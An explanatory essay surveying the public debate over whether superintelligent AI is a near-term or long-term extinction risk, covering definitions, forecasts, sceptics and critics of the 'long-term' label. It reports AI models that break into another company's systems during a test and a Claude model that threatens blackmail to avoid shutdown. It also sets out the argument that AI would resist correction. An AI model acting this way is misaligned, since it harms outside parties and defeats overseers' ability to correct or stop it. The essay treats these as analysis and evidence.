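# Is Superintelligent AI a Long-Term or a Near-Term Threat? The Public Debate over Timing and Existential Risk

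## What the terms mean and what "long-term" can refer to

Some AI researchers and commentators believe that AI far more capable than people may arrive this decade and could cause human extinction. Others think the threat is remote, or that nobody can predict when it will arrive. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reported both views in September 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that superintelligence could emerge within one to ten years, while Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said that AI would need years, if not decades, to match the full range of human skills. The two estimates overlap, but West's is for AI that equals people rather than surpasses them.

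### Levels of AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which some writers call digital general intelligence, is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, uses a stricter definition, under which AI must match or outperform humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tried to make the term measurable. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its scoring scheme draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists use to design intelligence tests, and covers ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. A score of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5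 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. Stronger models have since overtaken both, but GPT-5's uneven scores help explain why two people can look at the same system and disagree about how far off AGI is.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, traced part of that disagreement to differing definitions. The paper tested the claim that current systems are already AGI, because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on a psychological profile, or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, did not. Neither did Google DeepMind's levels, which placed the leading language models of the time at the first level, "Emerging AGI", and kept the usual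 meaning of the term for a higher one. Economic definitions could not settle the question without evidence that AI was replacing human labour. The comparison shows how "AGI is here" and "AGI is decades away" can rest on much the same facts. However, a single author chose and scored the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so it illustrates the problem but does not measure it.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns against building it, gave CBS News an example that would certainly qualify: a cluster of AIs that together are smarter than all eight billion people. Transformative AI is defined by its effects. It changes society or the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not it resembles a human mind. A set of specialised systems could in principle do that, so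 a forecast of transformative AI is not necessarily a forecast of AGI, let alone superintelligence.

A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. The most informative timelines give probabilities for a range of years, because a single year doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. In surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, experts gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A reporter could use those answers to write an accurate headline about either the next few years or the middle of the century.

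### Existential and catastrophic risk

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Even a world war with conventional weapons counts as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from it. Those who distinguish catastrophic risk from existential risk use the term for harm of this kind, which is very large in scale but which humanity as a whole would survive.

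Bostrom's definition of existential risk also covers futures in which people survive but their prospects are permanently ruined. Most of the public debate is about extinction, and in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) propose using the term mainly for that. They also found people on both sides using different terms interchangeably. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist who warns of extinction, appeared to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere and has criticised the focus on extinction, moved between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks", and contrasted them all with risks that are "immediate" and "tangible". Gomez's usage conflates severity with timing, making a risk sound distant merely because it is extreme.

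### The argument for extinction

Swoboda and colleagues describe two ways AI might end humanity. The first is accident or misuse, which does not require AI smarter than people. For instance, a small group could use AI to design a lethal pathogen. The second dominates the literature and usually does require AGI or superintelligence, because it involves AI pursuing its own goals.

The argument is that a very capable system may end up with goals that do not match human ones, because it is hard to specify exactly what people want a machine to do. King Midas discovered this difficulty when his wish turned his food to gold. Whatever its goals, the system can better achieve them if it keeps running, acquires resources and keeps those goals unchanged, so it is likely to resist when people notice the problem and try to switch it off or correct it. If it is also far better than they are at planning,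 persuasion and finding weaknesses in other systems, their attempt fails and they lose control for good. People could then die as a side effect. Bostrom imagined someone asking a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems must be able to undermine control, tend to use that ability, and be deployed where they have the opportunity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also counts a passive version, in which people cede control without AI systems acting to take it. Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Some find extinction plausible, while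 others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

A predicted date for superintelligence is therefore mainly a prediction of when the first of those conditions, capability, will be met. Someone can expect superintelligence within five years and still think extinction is unlikely. Another person can think extinction is very likely once superintelligence exists, but expect neither to happen this century.

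### Good's intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave a reason to think that the gap between AGI and superintelligence could be short. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) considered a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and the better machine could design a better one again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

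Later versions of the argument start earlier in the process, with any AI good enough to improve itself. AGI would meet that condition if it could do the work of the people who now build AI, and superintelligence might follow soon after. Someone who expects AGI in ten years would then find it hard to argue that superintelligence will not arrive until the end of the century. Researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement, and CBS News reported that experts who disagree about dates generally agree that it would be a key breakthrough.

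Good regarded the prospect with hope, and opened the paper by stating that human survival depends on building the machine early. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was more pessimistic. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) objected that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Vinge also quoted Good's forecast that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but this does not refute the reasoning about self-improvement, which doesn't specify how fast the improvement would happen. Each machine may be able to design a better successor, but the explosion could still take decades if every round requires slow experiments or new chip factories.

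### Three meanings of "long-term"

People who call the risk from superintelligence "long-term" may mean that the danger is far off, that its consequences would last a very long time, or that only someone with an unusual moral concern for the far future has reason to worry about it. Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

In everyday use, a "long-term" threat is one that will arrive far in the future, and this is the only meaning on which forecasts of AI progress bear directly. The term can also refer to lasting consequences, which are part of the definition of existential risk. Bostrom wrote that existential disasters damage the course of human civilisation "for all time to come". *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) examined a later version of Bostrom's scheme, in which such a risk is "transgenerational" because it affects everyone now alive and all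 the generations that could come to exist. An existential risk that might strike tomorrow is therefore also long-term in this second sense.

"Long-term" can refer to how far away an event is or to how long its consequences last. Suppose that astronomers found an asteroid ten kilometres across and calculated that it would hit the Earth in five years. Bostrom estimated that an asteroid would probably have to be three to ten kilometres across to cause human extinction, so this one could plausibly do it. The impact would be near-term, and a government would have to start work at once on a way to divert the asteroid, perhaps a rocket with a nuclear bomb. But the consequences would be long-term, because no later generation would ever live. A recession in 2090, by contrast, is far away, but most people alive then would see the end of it.

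The remaining meaning comes from longtermism, the moral view that improving the far future is a key priority because so many people may live in it. The journalist Matthew Yglesias's 2022 Slow Boring article, *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show where the view makes a difference. Parfit compared a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. He thought most people would see the two outcomes as similar, but he saw a vast gap between them, because the 70 million or so survivors of the first war could rebuild and have descendants for thousands of years. Seeing that gap requires some concern for people who do not yet exist, but wanting to prevent either war does not.

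Yglesias thought that the AI case resembled the simple wish to prevent the war. Self-described longtermists were claiming a significant chance that AI would cause extinction within 20 to 40 years. That factual claim is very contentious, but adding that someone should try hard to prevent the extinction does not make it more so. Yglesias compared it with discovering, while working on bed nets, a new malaria parasite that was very likely to wipe out humanity within current lifetimes. The discoverer would need to convince others that the parasite was real, but would not need to change their moral philosophy. The blogger Scott Alexander had made a similar case that April in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), where he preferred to argue about whether there is a high chance that everyone will die soon, instead of whether anyone knows how present actions will affect the year 30,000.

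Eli Lifland, who tested such arguments, concluded instead that people do have to count future people to rank existential risk above other causes. Yglesias answered that few people face that choice, since most can do very little about AI and can still give money to global health. The two positions are partly compatible. How a donor with a fixed budget ranks extinction against malaria may well depend on longtermism, but nobody needs longtermism to see that extinction within their own lifetime would be worth preventing.

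People who feared superintelligence also used the label "long-term." Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues put it in the title of *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which they wrote on behalf of an institute whose purpose was to prevent a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

### How the subject became public

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide readership in 2014. That year the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk warned publicly that AI might threaten humanity's existence, and in January 2015 both signed an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial. Discussion of the subject also used the vocabulary of the far future. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book for the journal *Futures*, called it a must-read for anyone interested in "the long-term future of humanity".

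Two public statements in the spring of 2023 tied the warning much more closely to current events. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute on 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. Musk signed it, and it eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The letter put dangers on very different timescales into a single list of questions about whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, to automate away all jobs, to develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace people, and to risk losing control of civilisation. Its notes cite Bostrom's book alongside a paper on the dangers of large language models co-written by Timnit Gebru, who later became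 a leading critic of extinction warnings.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. Its single sentence calls for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center, a San Francisco non-profit, explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks while so many others were under discussion. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but leaders from Meta did not. The Los Angeles Times article *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) presented the statement as a sequel to the March letter, though the statement omits the letter's demand for a pause and its concerns about propaganda and jobs.

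The sentence contains no date or explanation of how extinction would happen. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, attributed the danger to "future AIs" and distinguished it from "immediate AI risks" such as misinformation. He urged governments and industry to confront both. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war suggests more urgency than the word "future" does, because governments already prepare for those threats and either could begin in any year.

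## The case that superintelligence is distant or too uncertain to date

In 2015, eight years before the *Statement on AI Risk*, Andrew Ng gave the best-known argument for leaving the problem to later generations. Ng had taught AI at Stanford and worked on it at Google, and was then at Baidu, the Chinese search company. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars.

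Ng argued that nobody alive today can do anything useful about dangerous AI, just as nobody can do anything useful about pollution on Mars. People might colonise Mars in a few hundred years, and pollution might then kill some of them. He thought human-level intelligence would require algorithms very different from those of 2015, and cited machine translation as evidence. The systems of the time had processed nearly all the text that exists in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that people must learn in some other way. On this reasoning, engineers cannot design safeguards for a future machine until they know how it will learn.

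The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have since made a similar point. They wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about preparing for an industrial world, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers.

Ng told Splinter that AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. In a written answer, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he said that all AI researchers hope for a breakthrough and none can predict when it will come. These claims are in tension, because someone who cannot predict a breakthrough cannot be sure that it is centuries away. Unlike some other sceptics, Ng did not claim that superintelligence is impossible.

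A government can ignore superintelligence if it will never exist, and can wait if it is centuries away. But if nobody can predict when it will arrive, the government has some reason to prepare now, as it would for an earthquake.

At the time, a commenter in the forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI) pointed out a weakness in the comparison with Mars. Before Mars could be overpopulated, settlers would have to land, survive and raise many generations of children, so they would see the problem coming. If Good was right about the intelligence explosion, the people who build AGI may get much less warning of superintelligence.

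Ng's claim that preparation is useless is also weaker now that researchers have powerful systems to study. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional body for AI researchers, published a report on the state of the field in March 2025. Its chapter on ethics and safety, chaired by Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, concludes that recent advances have made some once-futuristic questions current, including how to keep AI systems safe. Five years earlier, according to AAAI (2025), most researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading AI system by telling it in English to respond as someone like Gandhi might. The chapter also calls today's methods "extremely brittle". Work on these methods will be of limited use if AGI needs a completely different design, as many researchers expect.

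### Whether current methods can reach AGI

In a survey in the AAAI report that sceptics often cite, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) used this result, along with Ng's remark, to argue that AGI and superintelligence were remote and that researchers had plenty of time to make them safe. It listed abilities that current systems lacked, including long-term planning, continual learning, memory, causal reasoning, and dealing with the physical world.

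Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was one of the most prominent researchers to hold this view. In early 2025 he told the news agency AFP that scaling up large language models would not lead to human-level AI (quoted in Fortune, 2025). LeCun and Jacob Browning went further in a 2023 paper cited by Brookings, writing that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. In 2024, LeCun said that human-level AI of any kind would take "years, maybe decades".

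In its survey, AAAI asked about a method rather than a date, so a respondent could think that scaling will fail and still expect someone to find the missing idea next year. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 67% of respondents were academics, so at most a third worked at the companies that build the largest systems. Academics may be more cautious because, as the AAAI chapter describes, funding and interest collapsed several times after AI researchers promised too much, and the field learned to avoid speculating about the future. That experience might make researchers better judges of hype, or slower to recognise a real change.

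Progress in 2026 has weakened part of this argument. Brookings claimed that AI models were no longer improving exponentially, as they had in 2022 and 2023, and cited an Apple paper that found that "reasoning" models collapse on hard versions of simple puzzles. In October 2026, OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of about three hours of computing per problem, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #189*. The next month, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* covers that proof and others that followed. These results make it very hard to maintain that such systems cannot reason beyond what they have read.

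However, Brookings had also observed that recent gains were concentrated in science, mathematics, logic and coding, where a computer can check whether an answer is right and the model can learn from the result. The new proofs fit that pattern. They do not show that AI can learn on the job for months or repair a boiler. Even Scott Alexander, who put the chance of AGI by 2034 at 50% in *My AI Opinions* (2026), listed a bottleneck in memory and continual learning among the things that could delay it.

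Sceptics also point out that nobody has seen an intelligence explosion. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argued that sixty years after Good's paper there were still no examples of sustained self-improvement. Experiments designed to produce it had yielded modest gains that levelled off after one or two rounds, and people had conceived every major advance in the design of AI models. El Louadi also noted that annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025.

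The comparison with MMLU is weak evidence, because scores can't exceed 100% and yearly gains had to shrink as models approached that limit. The sixty years without an intelligence explosion don't prove much either, because Good's process begins only when machines can do the work of their designers, and for nearly all of that time they plainly could not.

Brookings wrote in July 2025 that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as a human technician. By August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were defending a much more modest position. An essay from that month in their list *At a glance* argues from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. This is still evidence that an intelligence explosion hasn't begun, but it gives much less support to the view that one is remote.

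### How long AI takes to change the world

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change for a different reason, which does not depend on AI hitting a technical limit. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, spreading as earlier general-purpose technologies did. By "normal" they mean that people should see AI as one of these technologies and not as a new kind of being. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also call electricity and the internet normal technologies.

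They divide the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk illustrate this with computer programming. Large language models are the method, an AI code editor is the product, and early adoption means individuals making simple apps. Adaptation would come when software is routinely tailored to each person.

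Each stage has its own speed limit. A better model can appear in months, but users need time to learn what it can do. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that nearly a year after OpenAI first released models that "think" before answering, hardly anyone was using them. Institutions can take far longer. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are now obvious. An AI that improved its own design could not remove such obstacles, because they lie outside it. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence.

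This argument has held up better in 2026 than the argument about scaling. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, for example, does not change how a hospital is run. In a July 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the changes to take "decades, not months or years". The interviewer, Yascha Mounk, recalled someone in Silicon Valley predicting in 2017 that robots would be building skyscrapers on a nearby green field within eighteen months, but California still had a housing crisis nine years later.

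But Mounk also thought that a change on the scale of electricity sounded fairly abnormal. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, came to much the same conclusion. It interpreted the normal-technology view as predicting that AI would progress gradually over the next few decades to AGI or something very like it, and could then replace people in much of what they do. If that interpretation is right, the disagreement with those who expect AGI sooner is partly about pace.

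Some critics have conceded part of the argument. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputed that advanced AI would spread slowly and that strict speed limits exist. Alexander, who wrote that reply, later estimated separately when AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge jobs and how much longer it will take before AI actually does half of them. He gave a 50% chance that this second period will last less than ten years and a 25% chance that it will last less than three. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them, and Alexander thought that AI was spreading faster.

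The more serious objection is that slow adoption may not protect anyone from a superintelligence. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay comparing the two sides, traces the disagreement to where progress happens. In *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote, AI systems improve themselves in relative isolation inside a laboratory. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, researchers need feedback from real-world use at every step, so a slow-moving economy also slows the research. If *AI 2027* is right, slow adoption by courts and hospitals hardly matters.

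Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI causes harm when people deploy it rather than when they develop it, which gives society many chances to intervene. An incident in July 2026 makes that distinction look less secure. During a test in which OpenAI had disabled some of its models' safeguards, the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This harmed an outside company before any customer had used the models in that form. The incident is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that safety depends on controls outside the AI, but here the developer needed those controls during development.

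### Whether superintelligence is possible at all

Narayanan and Kapoor also hold a version of "never". They call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible", depending on how one defines it. In their view, people owe their abilities mainly to their tools, which now include AI, rather than to their biology. A machine should therefore be compared with trained people who have good software, not with an unaided human brain. They think few real tasks resemble chess, where raw computation lets a machine far outperform people. In forecasting an election, for example, they expect a skilled team with simple tools to get nearly as much as anyone can out of the available information, and they attribute the remaining uncertainty to chance.

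Alexander objected that there is no particular reason to think evolution made people the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never claimed that biology sets the limit. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a related argument that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow until it becomes omniscience. He reasons that every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will eventually be more intelligent than people in the same sense. He added that Pinker had been doubting further progress since about 2019, when GPT-2 was new.

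Pinker is right that no machine will know everything, but the argument for extinction requires only one capable enough to escape human control. To rule out such a machine, sceptics would have to show that people using AI will always keep up with AI acting alone. Mathematical results from 2026 give each side some support. A person and a model proved the Riemann hypothesis together, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. OpenAI's solutions, which took about three hours of computing each, suggest that the model needed much less help.

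### Forecasts as prophecies

Some sceptics accept that superintelligence may be possible but object to how people forecast what it would do. Michael Vermeer studies the security risks of new technologies at RAND, an American research organisation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), he regards predictions of extinction as "prophecies" that people mistake for quantitative forecasts. Each relies on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction.

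Vermeer and colleagues had looked for such a path in a 2025 study of nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. They found that each route would require human action, and that whoever attempted it would still have to overcome significant constraints. Part of the difficulty is that even the nuclear war in Parfit's example, which kills 99% of humanity, falls short of extinction. But the researchers wrote that they could not rule extinction out.

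Even if killing everyone required human action, people might provide it. A terrorist group might do so willingly, and an AI system might deceive or pay others who did not understand what they were helping to do. The lack of a convincing route also does not show that none exists. A beginner can be confident of losing to a chess champion without being able to predict any of the champion's moves. The analogy is limited because a chess player can always be checkmated, but there may be no practical way to kill everyone. Anyone who relies on it still has to explain why greater intelligence would overcome the physical obstacles that RAND identified.

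The philosopher David Thorstad questions an earlier, untested assumption in the argument, that AI systems would seek power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would help an AI achieve many goals, but it does not follow that the AI would do anything to get power. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals too, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for extinction needs a much stronger claim, that many AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad argues that neither the usual informal arguments nor a leading set of mathematical theorems establishes this claim.

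Thorstad also tested a famous example in which a superintelligence, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. He asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model could identify what was wrong with the plan, but not that a model will always act accordingly. Brookings describes Anthropic tests in which a Claude model sometimes threatened to reveal a researcher's affair if he shut it down before it had finished its task. Blackmail is far less extreme than taking over the world, so Thorstad's objection stands, but GPT-4o's refusal in conversation does little to support it.

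Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that predictions are guesses, not facts, and has written that they are "all over the place because we are clueless". In 2023, nine forecasters put the chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. In another study, a group of 89 forecasters and experts put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Some of the gap exists because the first group considered an extra century and a less extreme outcome. Even so, a gap this large suggests that the figures reflect forecasters' opinions more than the actual risk.

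Véliz thinks the lower estimates of the risk are probably closer to the truth, but they too depend on assumptions that nobody can test, so they do not establish that the risk is low. Forecasts of technology may deserve more trust than forecasts of its consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author of *AI 2027*, made "eerily accurate" predictions in 2021 about what AI would be able to do in the following years, but his predictions about its effects on society were much less successful. Someone could reasonably conclude that forecasters can roughly date the arrival of AGI but cannot predict what happens afterwards.

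### Denials of a catastrophe by 2030

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, has often disputed particular dates. In November 2025, Kokotajlo pushed back the date in *AI 2027*. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus took this as confirmation that AGI would probably not arrive this decade, and complained that the United States had built its policy and much of its economy on the opposite belief.

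Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and repeated the warning to the television presenter Anderson Cooper. In September 2026, Marcus (2026) disputed the 2030 date in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replying that machines were not trying to take over the world and would not be any time soon. He wrote that they were not superintelligent either, though they "presumably" would be eventually, so his position is clearly "not soon" rather than "never". He added that even a superintelligence with a motive would need some way to kill every last person, and that he had never seen a sophisticated explanation of how it could.

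The progress of 2026 makes it harder to be confident that AGI will not arrive this decade. But it doesn't supply the missing explanation of how everyone would die, and that gap is the stronger part of Marcus's case against 2030.

Much of the press was also discussing a forecast that perhaps nobody had made. The Irish Times reported that an Anthropic whistleblower, Coxon, had put the chance of AI killing all humans by 2030 at more than 10%. As quoted in the Los Angeles Times, however, Coxon gave the date without a probability. The probability came from Evan Hubinger, a current Anthropic researcher, who was talking about the next decade. By that account, the reported forecast combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date. Showing that humanity will survive 2030 would rebut Coxon's claim but not Hubinger's estimate, which runs to 2036.

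Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, went further than Marcus. In remarks quoted by Financial Express in 2026, he called predictions of an AI apocalypse "complete nonsense" and put the chance that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero. Nvidia supplies much of the hardware for AI, so Huang has an interest in AI's continued growth. That doesn't make him wrong, but a probability of exactly zero requires more certainty than the forecasts he was rejecting. His confidence also depends on the laboratories making AI safe. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #188*, an account of a long interview with Huang that autumn, he regards safety as an engineering problem and expects them to solve it. When asked to suppose that they can't, he becomes a safety hawk, because he comes from an industry whose products have to work every time.

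## The case against calling superintelligence a long-term threat

In April 2023, a month after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, rejected the "long-term" label in a TIME essay, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023). The essay compared the public response to AI with the film *Don't Look Up*, in which celebrity gossip draws more attention than news of an approaching asteroid. Among the excuses Tegmark listed for ignoring the danger was "It won't hit us for a long time." He quoted Ng's remark about Mars as an example, and answered that superintelligence is "even more short-term than e.g. climate change and most people's retirement planning."

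### Tegmark's argument

Tegmark reasoned that AGI might be less than 20 years away and that superintelligence might follow within a year. The danger would then fall within the period people already plan for. A 35-year-old saving to retire at 65 is preparing for something 30 years off, and many governments have climate targets for 2050.

Tegmark's evidence that AGI might be near was mostly that experts had changed their minds. Hinton had told CBS that he used to expect general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less, and that even five was possible. Tegmark also cited a Microsoft paper that found "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, and Bengio's view that GPT-4 basically passed the Turing test, which researchers had once regarded as a test for AGI. Futurism, reporting on the essay, thought the Microsoft paper read more like marketing and found Bengio more convincing.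 Neither establishes when AGI will arrive, since a system can show early signs of general ability long before anyone works out how to develop the remaining abilities.

Tegmark relied on Good's intelligence explosion and the forecasting site Metaculus to argue that superintelligence could soon follow AGI. Metaculus users expected the gap to be less than a year. People take years to develop each new generation of technology, but Tegmark thought each round might take weeks or hours if AI did all the work. Some researchers had told him that large language models were unlikely to improve themselves that quickly. He replied that, in Good's argument, the design can change along the way. Einstein's brain, he argued, did better physics than GPT-4 after learning from far less data, and it ran on 12 watts, so much better designs must be possible and an AGI could look for them. The example does show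 that better designs exist, but it gives little indication of how long an AGI would need to find one.

Both premises were forecasts in 2023, and Tegmark worded them cautiously, but the conclusion is much less cautious. If someone thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2043 and that, if it does, superintelligence has a 50% chance of following within a few years, the chance of both is 25%. That is too low to justify saying that superintelligence *is* a short-term issue.

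However, people save for retirement without knowing whether they will live to 65. A 25% chance of superintelligence within about 20 years would be a good reason to prepare now, even though superintelligence would probably not arrive in that time. Tegmark's claim is therefore weak as a prediction but much stronger as advice about when to start preparing.

It is too early to judge the prediction, since the five years Hinton considered possible end in 2028 and his 20 years end in 2043. In an interview for The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), Tegmark said that estimates now ranged from two to ten years and that people had more or less stopped saying 50 or 100. He said he was very humble about the date.

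### Why longtermism is not needed

Even someone who agrees with Tegmark about the date might call the threat "long-term" because the people who worry about it often call themselves longtermists. Scott Alexander thought the longtermist framing put listeners off needlessly. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, he observed that discussions of AI risk often began by asking people to value their descendants in the year 30,000 as much as themselves. He preferred to tell anyone under about 50 that AI might kill "you and everyone you know". The age limit fits the forecast he used, in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, when someone who was 50 at the time Alexander wrote will be 80.

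Alexander did think longtermism could change a decision, and gave a hypothetical example. A donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain, or remove a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, and a donor who counts only the living should be indifferent. A longtermist would choose to prevent the war, because the war would also stop all future generations from existing. But nobody can end poverty for a billion people with certainty, and Alexander included that option to make the numbers balance. He thought real choices of this kind were rare.

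Matthew Yglesias reached the same view in Slow Boring. By then, Cotra had moved the median forecast from about 2050 to 2040 and had said that AI systems would probably take over eventually unless people did more to prevent it. Yglesias joked that the takeover would come before a new roof needed replacing. He argued that if the forecast is right, it matters to people who care about their town, fish, art, or only themselves and their families.

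*Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (Lifland, 2022) summarises an argument by Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, that at least a 1% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe is enough to justify working on the problem without longtermism. Lifland objected that Nanda hadn't calculated how much difference the work would make. This matters because working on a large risk is a poor use of a career if nobody can reduce it.

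Some of the people who had spread the "longtermist" label came to regret it. Claire Zabel (2023) drew on experience running a "longtermist" recruitment team at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. In *EA and Longtermism*, Zabel wrote that the word suggests sustainability and far-off concerns, which is misleading if the technology is imminent. Zabel thought the emphasis on longtermism had made more sense ten years earlier, when existential risks seemed less likely to arise soon and people needed another reason to work on them. Zabel also gave the best evidence against dropping the emphasis, noting that few of the people then working full-time on AI and biological risks had joined because of existential risk alone.

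These arguments all depend on the risk being fairly large. Holden Karnofsky acknowledges this in *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented* (Cold Takes). He wanted people to work on AI even on modest assumptions about how many lives were at stake, because he considered the risk very big and very neglected, but he was less sure that anyone should if the risk were tiny. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million may well need longtermism to justify spending much on reducing it.

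### One person's risk

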